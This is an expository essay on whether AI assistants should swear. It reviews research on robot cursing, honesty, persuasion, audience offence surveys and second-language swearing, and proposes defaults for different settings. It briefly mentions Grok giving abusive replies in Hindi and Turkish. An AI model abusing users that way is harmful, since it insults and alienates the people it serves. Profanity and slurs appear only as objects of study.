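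People disagreed about the robot's cursing. One student thought the profanity made the robot funnier and "a little more lifelike", while another found it more aggressive and less kind. A participant in the library said, "I actually didn't like it and I am a swearer." So a user who swears may not want an assistant to swear back.

### What the robot results can rule out

A finding of "no significant difference" means that the researchers couldn't tell any effect of swearing apart from chance. Swearing may still have had an effect, and a study with few participants is more likely to miss one.

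The library robot study had only 17 or 18 people in each group, far too few to settle much. It could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, which would be a very large effect for a single word. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Mind the Style* that comparing two groups takes about 64 people in each to detect a medium effect (half a standard deviation), and 170 to 180 in each to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

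When the robot said "dammit", 15 out of 17 people (88%) found it relatable, compared with 11 out of 17 (65%) when it said "oops", a difference of only four people. A rough calculation gives a range from 4 percentage points in favour of "oops" to about 51 in favour of "dammit", so swearing could have made the robot much more relatable or done nothing. The funniness scores are more informative, because they make it unlikely that "dammit" was more than about 0.6 points funnier than "oops" on the five-point scale.

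The online studies are more sensitive because each person rated every version. The researchers planned for a medium effect, which required about 60 people, and both studies had more. So we can be fairly confident that cursing didn't make the robot seem much warmer or much more competent in these videos. The studies could still have missed a small improvement, and Derner and colleagues say that differences in a chatbot's style usually have small-to-medium effects on outcomes like trust and satisfaction.

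The result for closeness might be one of these small effects. It was significant among students, and in the same direction but not significant among the general public. Shippy and colleagues suggest cursing as "a shortcut for building rapport", which seems too generous because swearing increased discomfort and reduced likeability in both online studies, but significantly increased closeness in only one.

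The robot also swore about its own clumsiness, whereas an assistant that calls a user's landlord a bastard is taking the user's side. And nine seconds is too short for a relationship to develop. The studies are therefore better evidence of whether people will tolerate a swearing machine than of whether it can bond with them.

Shippy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot playing cards with people cheated, insulted them or cursed. The cheating and the insults left lasting bad feelings, but people found the cursing amusing. This suggests that people tolerate swearing from a machine, and that they mind rude treatment from it more than swear words. It also supports the distinction between swearing at people and swearing in their company.

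### What an assistant loses by staying clean

If clean language always made an assistant seem cold, that would be a reason to let it swear, and some people do find assistants too formal. In *Fitting the Message to the Moment* (2025), a study of messages about stress that a language model wrote to fit people's calendars, participants found the messages stiff and obviously machine-written, which made them less willing to trust the system or tell it personal things. The researchers suggest that models should mirror the user's conversational tone. But the study had only eight participants, recruited through personal contacts, and did not compare clean messages with ones that contained swearing.

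Larger experiments show that an assistant can be warm without swearing. In *It seemed like an annoying woman*, Vanderlyn, Weber and colleagues (2021) had 127 people ask a chatbot about registering for university exams. It gave everyone the same information in a warm, matter-of-fact or impersonal style. The warm version, for example, told a student who had missed the deadline that it was "really sorry". Only the warm version was significantly more likeable than the impersonal one.

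Derner and colleagues found something similar when 312 people used a chatbot to locate an embassy on a map. Satisfaction was about six points higher with the chatbot's friendly version than with its direct version, on a scale from 19 to 133. With the friendly version, 76% of people found the right building, compared with 62% with the direct version. The friendly version offered encouragement and repeated its instructions to people who seemed confused, so its tone may not explain all of the difference.

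In that experiment, a third group got plain written directions with no chatbot and found the embassy most often, so someone who only wants directions may be better off without a chatbot. When people rated naturalness and helpfulness separately, they didn't rate the friendly chatbot higher than the direct one on either.

Language models can also get very high ratings for rapport while using clean language. In *On LLM Wizards* (2024), people who chatted with language models rated their rapport 4.40 out of 5 on average, though the models' messages contained almost nothing toxic. The study didn't include a version that swore, so we can't tell whether swearing would have raised the score, but it could have added at most 0.6 points.

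An assistant can probably get most of the available rapport from being warm and informal. "Ugh, what a nightmare, let's sort it out" already sounds friendly, so adding "fucking" before "nightmare" would help only if it built more rapport. Comparing a swearing assistant with a stiff one would overstate the benefit of swearing, because the two would also differ in warmth and informality.

### Staying clean, refusing and scolding

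An assistant can avoid swearing without being unhelpful or prim, though people sometimes assume otherwise. Suppose a user writes, "my fucking flight's been cancelled, find me another one." An assistant could reply, "That's rotten luck. There are two later flights tonight." This does everything the user asked, and most people would probably not notice the missing swear word.

Refusing a task, such as writing a sweary birthday poem, is different. The experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!* gives some idea of how people react to refusals. Its 480 participants rated replies to requests in four sensitive categories, including offensive language. The replies ranged from "I can't answer that" to full help. In between, the chatbot explained its refusal, offered something related, or gave a vague answer without saying no.

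People reacted best when the chatbot did what they asked, even when the researchers had given them a malicious reason for asking. Of the other replies, a vague answer worked best and cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. People's reactions depended most on whether the reply matched what they expected.

These results apply only partly to swearing. One request was for classic jokes, which the participant was supposed to want either for a light-hearted book or to offend people. That is very different from asking an assistant to say "shit". An assistant also couldn't use a vague answer to avoid writing a sweary poem, because the user would immediately notice that the swearing was missing.

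The finding about expectations is more useful. A user who asks an assistant to swear has reason to be disappointed if it doesn't, but one who only swore in passing probably expected a normal answer. If assistants began to swear more often, more users would expect it, and an assistant that didn't swear could disappoint more of them.

Scolding means commenting on the user's language, for example by replying "Please keep this respectful" to the person with the cancelled flight. None of these experiments tested that directly. The nearest evidence is the matter-of-fact chatbot in the study by Vanderlyn and colleagues, which answered a student who had missed the deadline with "You have to pay attention to registration deadlines!" Although the chatbot hadn't sworn, seven people complained that it was rude or harsh, and one called it "curt and sort of accusatory". An assistant that corrects people's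 language will probably annoy them in the same way, and it can leave their language alone without swearing itself.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies includes a text assistant that swears. A good test would give people the same help with the same problem, such as a lost file or a cancelled flight, from an assistant that was formal, casual without swearing, or casual with some swearing. Participants should know that they are talking to a machine. Without the casual version that doesn't swear, researchers could mistake the effects of informality for the effects of swearing.

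The study would also need to include people who swear first and people who don't, since accommodation theory predicts that they will react differently. That makes six groups. To detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations between any two of them, the researchers would need about 170 to 180 people in each, or more than 1,000 in total. That is a large sample for a psychology experiment, though a company with a billion users could easily find that many people.

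A swearing assistant is funny partly because people don't expect it, and the humor may wear off by the following week. A study of swearing and rapport should therefore test the same people over several weeks rather than in one conversation, and report how many disliked the swearing as well as the average score. If the average improved slightly but one user in twenty came to hate the assistant, a developer would have good reason to make swearing optional rather than switch it on for everyone.

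## How listeners judge a speaker who swears

Listeners also judge whether someone who swears is honest, intelligent and credible. In several experiments, a swear word or two made a message more persuasive, though people can also think less of the person who swore. The added persuasiveness is the more worrying effect for an assistant, because people act on what it tells them.

### Whether people who swear are more honest

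The claim that people who swear are more honest comes largely from *Frankly, we do give a damn* (Feldman, Lian and colleagues, 2016). In the first of its three studies, 276 people listed the swear words they used and liked most, said how often they swore, and filled in a "lie scale" of 12 yes-or-no questions such as "Are all your habits good and desirable ones?" Hardly anyone can truthfully say "yes" to that, so a "yes" counts as a probable lie. People who swore more gave fewer of these answers, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.34 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

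But someone who claims to have good habits may be telling the truth. Many people consider swearing a bad habit, so a person who never swears has one less reason to answer "no". De Vries, Hilbig and colleagues make a similar objection in *Honest People Tend to Use Less—Not More—Profanity*. If high scorers were lying, people who know them well should disagree with their answers. On a similar scale, people's self-descriptions agreed fairly well with their acquaintances' descriptions of them, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.45 in two studies where nothing was at stake.

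In their second study, Feldman and colleagues analysed the status updates of 73,789 Facebook users with a formula for detecting lies. The formula treats words like "I", "she" and "but" as signs of honesty, and verbs of motion and anxious words as signs of lying. Users who swore more scored as more honest, with a correlation of 0.20. The original formula counted all negative emotion words, but Feldman and colleagues counted only anxious ones, arguing that anger and swearing are so closely linked that including angry words would have distorted the result. That is reasonable, but the correlation was only 0.02 with the original formula, so nearly all of the finding depends on this change.

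The formula was also designed to distinguish false statements from true ones, and de Vries and colleagues point out that nobody had shown it could distinguish dishonest people from honest ones. Someone who writes chatty posts may swear and use "I" and "but" a lot without being any more truthful.

The third study compared American states and found that those whose Facebook users swore more scored higher on an index of government integrity, with a correlation of 0.35. The index covers things like whether a state has an independent ethics commission, so the result is very weak evidence about whether a person who swears is telling the truth.

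Some evidence suggests that people who swear are slightly less honest. De Vries and colleagues used data on 1,106 people, each of whom had a close acquaintance who also answered questions about them. Acquaintances were a little more likely to say that a person never swore if that person rated themselves as more honest and humble (a correlation of 0.24).

In an experiment that measured behaviour more directly, 139 people each tossed a coin twice in private and got €5 if they reported two successes. If everyone reported honestly, about 25% would claim the money. People who agreed with the statement "I never swear" claimed it at about that rate, and those who disagreed claimed it more often. But the correlation was only 0.09, and a rough calculation shows that chance could easily have produced it. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that swearers are more honest, but little reason to think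 they cheat more.

Feldman replied with an experiment in which members of the public took high scores on a lie scale as a sign of dishonesty. The result shows how people interpret the answers, but not whether those who gave them were lying. The critics repeated their warning about such scales in *Still Misinterpreting Lie Scales* (2018).

None of this evidence would show whether an assistant that swears is more honest than one that doesn't. A person's swearing may reflect their temperament, but an assistant's depends on its training and instructions, so a developer could make the same model swear more without making it more accurate. The relevant question for an assistant is whether swearing makes it seem more honest.

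### Seeming honest

Rassin and van der Heijden (2005), in *Appearing credible?*, first asked 76 students what they thought swearing showed about a statement. Of these, 38% said it was a sign of deceit, 16% said it was a sign of truthfulness, and the rest thought it made no difference. The researchers then gave other students a made-up statement to read, either with or without swear words. The statement was a suspect's denial in one experiment and a victim's account in another. Both times, the students found the version with swearing more believable.

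So people may be bad at predicting how swearing will affect them. If a developer asks users whether they would trust a chatbot that swears, people who would trust it more could still say no.

The experiments were small, however, and used an unusual situation. Someone falsely accused of a crime has good reason to be furious, so a calm denial might sound rehearsed. Feldman and colleagues cite a claim that innocent suspects are more likely than guilty ones to swear when they deny an accusation. The results may not apply to an assistant explaining how to fill in a tax form, since it hasn't been accused of anything.

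In other studies, swearing has mostly not made people more credible. In a persuasion experiment by Scherer and Sagarin, a speaker who said "damn" came across as more intense but no more credible. *The Power of Profanity* (Lafreniere, Moore and Fisher, 2022) found that a product reviewer who wrote "damn" was no more believable than one who wrote "darn" or "d@mn". Every version contained some form of "damn", though, so the comparison doesn't show whether a clean review would have seemed more or less believable than all three.

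### Speeches and politicians

People who argue that swearing persuades usually cite Scherer and Sagarin's 2006 experiment. According to PsyBlog's *The Persuasive Power of Swearing*, 88 participants were split into three groups, each given a speech arguing for lower tuition fees with the word "damn" at the beginning, at the end or nowhere. Barking Up The Wrong Tree's *Here’s How Persuasive You Are When You Swear* (2012) reproduces the summary of results, in which "damn" in either position made the speech significantly more persuasive.

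The audience already sympathised with the message, as Smithsonian Magazine notes, so the swearing strengthened an existing opinion. *Indecent influence* (Scherer, 2006), a dissertation from the same year, tested speeches that listeners agreed with and speeches they disagreed with, and replicated the benefit for the first kind. Strong swear words worked no better than weak ones, which Scherer hadn't expected. If "damn" persuades people as well as "fuck" does, an assistant that wants emphasis has little reason to use the stronger word.

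An Italian experiment suggests that swearing can help politicians. According to Pacific Standard's *Politicians Should Curse More*, participants read a blog post about unemployment by an invented candidate in a local election. In one version the situation had "pissed off everyone" and was "up shit creek", while in the other it "worries everyone" and was "tragic". Pacific Standard reports 110 participants, but Live Science's *Saying %$#@ May Help Politicians Get Elected* reports 101.

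*Swearing in Political Discourse* (Cavazza and Guidetti, 2014) found that swearing made a candidate's language seem more informal and improved people's impression of the candidate. It helped the male candidate more, because people liked the female candidate whether she swore or not. UC San Diego reports that women and minority politicians in the United States generally have less freedom to swear and may be judged more harshly when they do.

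Swearing had no direct effect on how likely people said they were to vote for the candidate. Cavazza and Guidetti did find an indirect effect. Swearing made the post seem informal, which improved people's impression, and those with a better impression were more willing to vote for the candidate. Such an effect can exist even if swearing wins no votes overall, because it may also put people off in some other way. The headline "Politicians Should Curse More" therefore goes too far.

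Participants also thought the sweary post was less persuasive, even though they liked its author more. Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that swearing may influence people without their noticing. People's opinion of swearing didn't match its effect on them, as with the students who said swearing was a sign of deceit.

### A damn quiet dishwasher

The best evidence on persuasion comes from Lafreniere and colleagues, who studied reviews because shoppers use them to decide what to buy. They began with 100,000 reviews from Yelp, which allows swearing, and 200,000 from Amazon, which doesn't. About 9% of the Yelp reviews and 3.5% of the Amazon reviews contained a swear word.

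On Yelp, reviews with swearing got 37% more "useful" votes than reviews without it, after adjusting for the review's age, length and star rating. Amazon readers also found reviews with swearing more helpful. But people who swear in reviews may be livelier writers in general, so these figures can't show that the swearing caused the difference.

The number of swear words seemed to matter too. Yelp reviews with one swear word got 35% more votes than clean reviews, and those with three got 71% more. With four or more, the advantage was about 20% and no longer statistically significant. Lafreniere and colleagues conclude that heavy swearing doesn't help, but only 263 reviews contained that much, so the data can't rule out a smaller benefit.

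Their experiments are more convincing, because they changed only the wording. People read a short review of a phone charger or a dishwasher and rated how much they liked the product on a seven-point scale:

| Participants | What varied in the review | Average liking for the product |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | Charged "fucking fast" / "fast" | 5.84 / 5.54 |
| 296 | "Damn quiet" / "super quiet" / "insanely quiet" | 6.00 / 5.64 / 5.50 |
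| 342 | Two swear words / none / five | 5.80 / 5.50 / 5.41 |
| 435 | "Damn fast" / "darn fast" / "d@mn fast" | 5.82 / 5.68 / 5.58 |

All the differences between the best version and the others were significant, except the one between "damn" and "darn". The differences were small, around a quarter to half a point, but each came from changing a few words at most.

Lafreniere and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that a swear word gives readers two pieces of information. "This dishwasher is damn quiet" suggests that the reviewer feels strongly and that the dishwasher is very quiet. Readers drew both conclusions. Without having heard either dishwasher, they rated the "damn quiet" one about half a point quieter than the "super quiet" one.

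Five swear words worked less well than two. The version with five called the charger a "fucker" and praised it as "fucking handy". Readers thought the two reviewers felt equally strongly, but they were more likely to attribute the heavy swearing to the reviewer's personality than to the charger. This makes sense, because if someone swears about everything, you can't tell from their swearing which things are unusually good. An assistant that swears in every reply would have the same problem.

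Disguising the word, as in "d@mn fast", also weakened the effect. Readers felt no closer to the reviewer who wrote "damn" than to the one who wrote "darn", which is a little more evidence that swearing builds less rapport than its defenders hope.

### Intelligence and likeability

For *Language choice matters*, DeFrank and Kahlbaugh (2019) had 138 people read two conversations and rate one man and one woman who took part in them. Neither speaker swore, or one did, or both did. The readers rated speakers who swore as less intelligent and less trustworthy, and had a worse overall impression of them. When a man and a woman were talking to each other, swearing also made the speakers seem less sociable, and the readers found the men who did it more offensive.

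The raters were reading other people's conversations. They weren't friends with the speakers and hadn't sworn first themselves. Someone who sees a screenshot of a chatbot swearing is in much the same position, and may judge the chatbot more harshly than the user in the conversation would. A developer who cares about its reputation should probably ask both users and outside readers what they think of the swearing.

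Teachers may also gain little by swearing when their students do. In one experiment, 396 participants read about an instructor responding to a student who had said "suck" or "damn". The instructor either matched the student's language or moved away from it. Participants saw the instructors who moved away from it as more similar to the student, which suggests that copying someone's swearing doesn't always bring people closer. An assistant is often in a teacher's position, explaining something to someone who knows less about it.

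The low ratings for intelligence fit a common but probably mistaken belief that people swear because they lack the vocabulary to say anything better. Mental Floss' *No Sh\*t* (2017) mentions a 2015 study in *Language Sciences* which found that people who swear a lot may have higher verbal abilities. But a listener who doesn't know this can still think less of someone who swears.

The prejudice that people swear because they lack other words should matter less for an assistant. A user who has seen it translate a contract into Portuguese is unlikely to doubt its vocabulary. The robot that cursed at its own mistakes seemed no less competent than the one that said "oops". People could still think a swearing assistant is careless or badly made, which would be a judgement on its developer.

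### Why the results conflict

Expectancy violation theory, which the communication researcher Judee Burgoon developed, is one possible explanation for these mixed results. We expect people to behave in certain ways, depending on who they are, our relationship with them and the setting. When someone breaks an expectation, we pay more attention to them and try to work out what the behaviour means. Whether we then think better or worse of them depends on what they did and how much we already like or value them.

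This fits the politicians well. Cavazza told Live Science that people often see politicians as distant from ordinary life, and that swearing makes them seem closer because people associate it with friendly conversation. Voters who expected a dull speech are pleasantly surprised when a candidate writes "up shit creek", but they would be unpleasantly surprised to hear a surgeon say it about an operation. The suspect's polite denial may have been the more surprising version, because people expect someone who is wrongly accused to be angry.

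The theory can also explain why a little swearing works better than a lot. One "damn" in an otherwise tidy review stands out, but by the fifth swear word the reader expects more.

The surprise theory explains the strength of the words less well. If surprise causes the effect, "fuck" should have a bigger effect than "damn", for better or worse, but Scherer found no difference between strong and weak words. Researchers can also use the theory to explain either result afterwards, by saying the surprise was welcome if swearing helped the speaker and unwelcome if it hurt. To test the theory properly, they would need to ask people beforehand how much swearing they expect from a particular speaker and how they would feel about it, then see whether the answers predict their ratings.

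Most people still expect an assistant to be polite, so an unprompted "fuck" will usually surprise them. Whether they like it probably depends on what they are using the assistant for. TechRadar's editor enjoyed the swearing when he was talking about a cartoon villain, but he might have felt differently if he had been asking about a lump in his neck. Someone who has chosen a sweary personality expects the swearing and probably won't notice it much.

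The surprise of a swear word can distract people even when they like it. Stapleton and colleagues describe experiments in which people watched a rapid sequence of words or images and often missed the item that came just after a taboo word. People read a chatbot's reply much more slowly, so the effect may be negligible there, but it is still a reason not to put a swear word right before the important part of an instruction, such as which of two wires to cut.

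### Trust that accuracy hasn't earned

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a cheap replacement battery is safe for their laptop. The assistant could answer "Yes, it's safe" or "Yes, it's damn safe". The second answer gives no more evidence, but the results on product reviews suggest that some readers would find it more convincing, which would leave them worse off if the assistant is wrong.

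The inference makes some sense when the speaker is a person. Lafreniere and colleagues explain that readers infer strong feelings from a swear word because the writer took a social risk by using it. A reviewer who calls a dishwasher "damn quiet" has presumably also heard it run. An assistant has taken no such risk and has never heard the dishwasher. Its training and the tone of the conversation may lead it to write "damn" whether or not the claim is true.

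More trust can sometimes help the user, though. Imagine that an assistant gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and the user accepts 80% without checking, whether or not they are right. The user accepts 72 right answers and eight wrong ones. If swearing raised the rate to 90% without helping the user tell right answers from wrong ones, they would accept 81 right answers and nine wrong ones. For film recommendations, this would be worthwhile, because the user would save time on nine answers and see one more bad film. For drug doses, one more wrong answer could do serious harm.

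People care about accuracy when they can tell whether a speaker is being accurate. In the experiments in *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy*, whether a fictional politician called Mr Smith told the truth had a medium-sized effect on how honest he seemed. Participants were also less tolerant of his attempts to incite the public when he lied. The researchers were more concerned that people put up with more from politicians when they judge honesty by sincerity rather than accuracy. But Mr Smith's audience could tell when he was lying, whereas someone who asks an assistant about a battery usually can't tell whether the answer is true, because they asked in order to find out.

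A defender of swearing can fairly object that clean phrases such as "absolutely", "without question" and "I'm certain" can also make a wrong answer sound right, and nobody wants to ban them. An assistant shouldn't use those phrases either unless it has good grounds. Swearing may just be a stronger way of adding emphasis, since "damn quiet" had a stronger effect than "super quiet" when Lafreniere and colleagues compared them.

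Swearing could also make people trust an assistant less. DeFrank and Kahlbaugh's readers found swearers less trustworthy, and in a study by Basoah and colleagues, speakers of African American English relied more on a model that used standard English than on one that used their own dialect. Too little trust can also do harm, if a user ignores a correct warning because the assistant swore. To find out whether swearing raises or lowers trust, researchers could give people a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without swearing, and count how many of each they accept.

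In principle, a developer could train a model to say "damn sure" only when it was very likely to be right, and users would then have good reason to trust it more when it swore. But "I'm about 95% sure" would be more informative. The swearing that Vals AI found in models' reasoning text tended to come just after something had gone wrong, so it would be a poor guide to when a model is right.

The problem is much smaller when the swearing doesn't support a factual claim. "That's a shit situation" expresses sympathy, and believing it a little too strongly won't harm the user. But a user who puts too much trust in "This will definitely fucking work", said about a command that deletes files, could lose files they need. If an assistant swears at all, it should swear about things like the user's bad luck or a badly designed printer, and keep its claims about batteries, medicines and file deletion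 plain.

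## Who objects, in which settings and languages

Whether a swear word offends depends on the word, the speaker, the listener and the setting. Researchers have measured this with imagined scenes on a university campus and with large surveys of television and radio audiences. These settings differ from a conversation with an AI assistant, but the results help to show where an assistant should be careful.

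### The dean, the student and the janitor

For *The pragmatics of swearing*, Timothy Jay and Kristin Janschewitz asked 121 students in Los Angeles to imagine a dean, a student or a janitor swearing in the dean's office, a dorm room or a campus parking lot. The speaker used one of nine words, ranging from mild ("crap", "hell", "idiot") to strong ("fuck", "cunt"). The students rated each of the 81 combinations from 1 to 7 for how offensive it would be and how likely they would be to hear it.

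The word, the place and the speaker all affected how offensive the swearing seemed. Native English speakers rated swearing by the dean about one point more offensive than by the student, and the strong words 2.7 points more offensive than the mild ones. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the word explained about twice as much of the variation in offence as the place did, and the place about four times as much as the speaker. But those proportions depend on the examples, since "damn" and "shit" would have produced a smaller difference than "idiot" and "cunt".

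The acceptability of swearing also depended on the combination of speaker and place. A student who swore in the dean's office was behaving very inappropriately, but the dean could swear there more acceptably than anywhere else on campus, because the office was the dean's own space. An assistant rarely has a space of its own, since a private chat belongs to the user and a bank's support chat belongs to the bank. It therefore makes sense for the user or the bank to set the tone.

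Students generally found swearing less offensive where they thought it more likely (a correlation of -0.44), as expectancy violation theory would predict. People might mind an assistant's swearing less if assistants swore more often, but the correlation can't show that, because people also avoid swearing where it would offend.

The scenarios didn't specify who was listening, but other research suggests that this matters too. In *Thirty shades of offensiveness* (2016), the linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele describes a survey of more than 2,300 people, who said they swore most with friends, then when alone, and less with family, colleagues and strangers. It isn't clear where an assistant fits on that list. Someone who types "fuck this" to a chatbot may feel as if they are swearing alone, and so not expect it to swear back.

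Insults also do more damage when they come from someone the listener trusts. In an older experiment by Jay, people read descriptions such as "shitty, greedy person" and said how much they would like the person described. They liked the person less when the description came from their best friend than from their worst enemy. If a user trusts an assistant as they would a friend and it calls their landlord a bastard, that could lower their opinion of the landlord, even though the assistant has heard only the user's side of the story.

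### What audiences object to

The most detailed recent figures on settings come from New Zealand. For *Language that may offend in broadcasting* (2025), the Broadcasting Standards Authority surveyed 1,501 adults online about 31 words in 12 kinds of broadcast. The table gives the percentage who found a word totally or fairly unacceptable in seven of the 12.

| Setting | "Arsehole" | "Fuck" | "Cunt" | The n-word |
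|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast radio host | 64 | 74 | 87 | 89 |
| News presenter | 63 | 72 | 86 | 88 |
| Person interviewed on the news | 49 | 60 | 83 | 85 |
| TV drama or comedy, 7pm to 8.30pm | 47 | 58 | 80 | 84 |
| Reality TV | 40 | 50 | 76 | 83 |
| TV drama after 8.30pm | 37 | 46 | 72 | 78 |
| Stand-up comedy after 8.30pm | 36 | 44 | 72 | 78 |

Objections to "fuck" vary by 30 percentage points across these settings, while objections to the n-word vary by only 11. So the right setting can make a swear word acceptable to many people, but it has much less effect on objections to a slur. This is another reason to have separate rules for the two.

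The speaker's role matters even within one programme. People were more tolerant of "fuck" from someone interviewed on the news than from the presenter. On talk radio, 63% objected to it from a caller and 72% from the host. One young woman in the survey said that hosts are professionals and should talk like professionals. A company's chatbot is rather like the host, and its user is like the caller.

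In the survey, 38% called "fuck" totally unacceptable on air in every setting. Presumably they make up most of the 44% who objected to it in late-night stand-up, so only about another 6% objected because of that setting. On breakfast radio, about 36% objected in addition to the 38%, and the remaining quarter or so didn't mind the word even there. The question was only about broadcasting, so some of the 38% might still accept the word in a private chat.

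Overall, 63% of people objected to "get fucked" and 56% to "fuck". This fits the distinction between swearing at people and swearing in their company, but it is only weak evidence because people rated the words without a sentence around them.

In British research, too, participants generally found swearing more acceptable than discriminatory language, and more acceptable after the 9pm watershed than before it. British channels shouldn't show material unsuitable for children before the watershed. Ipsos surveyed 4,289 adults and ran 24 focus groups for *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), published by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. According to Ofcom, the survey covered 183 words and phrases, which people rated for broadcast before and after the watershed.

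They were also more tolerant of offensive language on video-on-demand services, where viewers have more choice and control. This is probably the most useful finding for assistants. It supports letting people choose whether an assistant swears, since picking a sweary personality from a menu is much like picking a sweary film.

### Age, sex and religion

In New Zealand, the listener mattered about as much as the setting. Among men aged 40 to 59, 42% found "fuck" unacceptable in broadcasting, compared with 72% of women aged 60 and over. The figure for people under 30 was close to the national figure of 56%, so a developer could be wrong to assume that young adults are the most tolerant of swearing. Among men, the youngest were the most likely to object to "arsehole".

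Religion also mattered. 72% of Christians objected to "fuck", compared with 45% of people with no religion. The difference was slightly larger for "Jesus fucking Christ", at 84% and 53%, but there was no such difference for the n-word. The students who disliked hearing a robot say "Goddammit!" were also reacting to blasphemy. An assistant can easily avoid blasphemy by saying "for fuck's sake" instead of "for Christ's sake", but most people who aren't religious find "for fuck's sake" ruder.

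Among ethnic groups, Pacific people were the least accepting of strong language in general, and 69% of them objected to "fuck", compared with 52% of New Zealanders of European descent.

These averages are of little use for deciding how to talk to one person. An assistant usually has information about the product it is part of, but rarely about a user's age or religion, and guessing them from a name would be insulting even when the guess was right. Guessing would also often lead to the wrong decision, since more than a quarter of Christians didn't object to the word and nearly half of people with no religion did. The figures are more useful to a developer choosing a default for all users.

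Attitudes also change, though not always in one direction. The share of New Zealanders who would never accept "fuck" on air fell from 43% in 2013 to 37% in 2021, and was 38% in 2025. The share for "cunt" fell from 72% to 57%, then rose to 66%. The Broadcasting Standards Authority suggests that arguments in parliament made people more aware of the word as an insult to women. A model trained on old text could therefore be out of date about a word that people have started to mind again.

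### Swearing in a second language

Swear words in a foreign language often feel weaker than those in one's own, yet learners tend to rate them as more offensive than native speakers do. These findings are compatible because people can know, or think they know, that a word is offensive without feeling it strongly.

Dewaele surveyed 386 people who were fully fluent in two languages and used both constantly, and they still considered swear words weaker in their second language. In an experiment he reviews, 32 Turkish students in Boston sweated more in response to taboo words and reprimands in Turkish than to their English equivalents.

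Other laboratory studies found little difference between first and second languages. Mandarin speakers reacted about equally to insults and taboo words in Mandarin and English. Children of Latin American immigrants who had grown up speaking English in American schools responded similarly in Spanish and English, which suggests that early experience of a language matters more than whether it came first. People associate a word with the emotions of the situations in which they hear it, and someone who learned "fuck" from a teacher's warning has heard it in fewer arguments than someone who grew up with it.

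Dewaele asked 1,159 native speakers of English and 1,165 people who had learned it as a foreign language to rate 30 words and phrases, nearly all of them in short sentences such as "What a jerk!" The learners were less sure what 22 of the items meant. They rated 28 as more offensive than the native speakers did, and underrated only "cunt", the strongest word on the list. (Dewaele's text gives 29 rather than 28, but his table shows no difference for "shit".) Dewaele's possible explanation is that teachers warn learners about rude words, and learners then treat all of them as dangerous because they can't feel how strong each one is.

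The differences were largest for mild insults such as "idiot", "jerk" and "silly", and small for "fucking hell". So an assistant that jokingly calls a learner silly may cause more unexpected offence than one that says "shit" about the weather. Avoiding profanity may not be enough to make a friendly tone safe.

Jay and Janschewitz found something similar among their non-native speakers. The 26 who became fluent in English at 12 or older gave the scenarios an average offensiveness rating of 4.1 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for those who became fluent earlier. The non-native speakers as a whole also distinguished less between the dean and the student, which suggests that people learn that a word is rude before they learn in which situations it isn't rude.

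Both studies mostly involved people who spoke English well. Dewaele's learners rated their spoken English at 4.4 out of 5, and about a quarter of all his participants had doctorates. Somebody who uses an assistant because their English is poor may misjudge its swearing more often, or not recognise it as swearing.

### Carrying one language's habits into another

Suppose a Polish user chats with an assistant in English, says "fuck" in every other message, tells it to swear back, and then switches to Polish. If the assistant assumes it still has permission to swear, it might use "kurwa", a strong Polish swear word, which the user may find much harsher than anything said in English. Many of the Mandarin speakers in the laboratory study preferred English for anger and taboo phrases, and some people told Dewaele that swearing in another language let them get around the taboos of their own culture.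 For them, swearing in English is a way to avoid swearing in their first language. An assistant should therefore go back to clean language when the user changes languages, until the user shows that swearing is welcome in the new one.

Languages differ in when people swear as well as in which words they use. Japanese speakers have no custom of swearing when they hurt themselves, so a Japanese user who mentions a stubbed toe isn't expecting an assistant to say "kuso". A friendly English reply that includes swearing can therefore be inappropriate in another language, even when it is translated accurately.

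*Taboo language across the globe*, a study by Sulpizio and colleagues, covers 13 languages in 17 countries. Taboo words were strongly negative and emotionally arousing in all the languages, but how taboo or offensive people found them varied a good deal from country to country. A developer can expect every language to have such words, but can't tell how offensive they are by translating a list from English.

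A single language can need different lists of offensive words for different countries. When Dewaele compared 414 British and 556 American speakers, the Americans rated about a third of the words as more offensive than the British did, including "jerk". The British rated four as more offensive, including "bollocks". An American model that uses "bollocks" as a harmless Britishism may therefore offend British users.

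Grok's abusive replies in Hindi and Turkish show that a developer's trouble with swearing can start in a language other than English. The obvious precaution is to have native speakers in each country read the model's replies in full conversations and say which ones they would mind, though this costs more than translating a blocklist. A developer that can't afford it for a particular language should keep the assistant from swearing in its own voice in that language, but still let it translate and explain rude words.

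### Settings for an assistant

The New Zealand and British surveys covered broadcasting, so applying them to an AI assistant takes some guesswork. The closest evidence for six common settings follows.

| Setting | Closest evidence | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Private chat | Audiences tolerate more when they choose what to watch | Clean until the user lifts it |
| Coding tool | Professionals swear with close colleagues but seldom in writing | As in private chat, but keep the code itself clean |
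| Customer service | Audiences expect more restraint from hosts than from callers | Clean, even if the customer swears |
| Health or crisis support | Very little | Clean and warm, with no comment on the user's language |
| Classroom | Students expect more restraint from a dean than from each other | Clean, but free to quote and explain |
| Voice device in a shared room | Breakfast radio was the least tolerated of 12 settings | Clean, with swearing as a setting that an adult turns on |

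The evidence is strongest for voice devices. Several people may hear a kitchen speaker at once, as with breakfast radio, and some of them may be children. The person who asked the question may have said that swearing is fine, but the others haven't. A device that can't tell who is in the room should need more than a casual tone before it swears aloud. Listening alone on headphones is closer to a private chat.

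What an assistant writes in a coding tool often reaches people other than the programmer. A programmer may enjoy "this fucking bug" in the chat window but be much less happy to find it in a code comment, or in the note that explains a change to the rest of the team. Colleagues and sometimes clients read those, and they haven't agreed to the swearing. A programmer's permission for the assistant to swear should therefore cover only what it writes to the programmer.

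Health and crisis support is the hardest case. OpenAI's October 2025 release notes describe an update, guided by mental health experts, meant to help ChatGPT respond to people in distress in language that feels "supportive and grounding". That doesn't settle whether a swear word can be supportive. In reply to "I'm so fucking tired of chemo", one person would find "yeah, it's fucking unfair" a relief after weeks of being spoken to carefully, and another would feel that the assistant was making light of it. The second person may stop talking, and the assistant would never find out why. "That sounds exhausting, and it isn't fair" is nearly as warm and much less likely to go wrong. If the person then says they're sick of everyone being polite, the assistant has a good reason to speak more casually.

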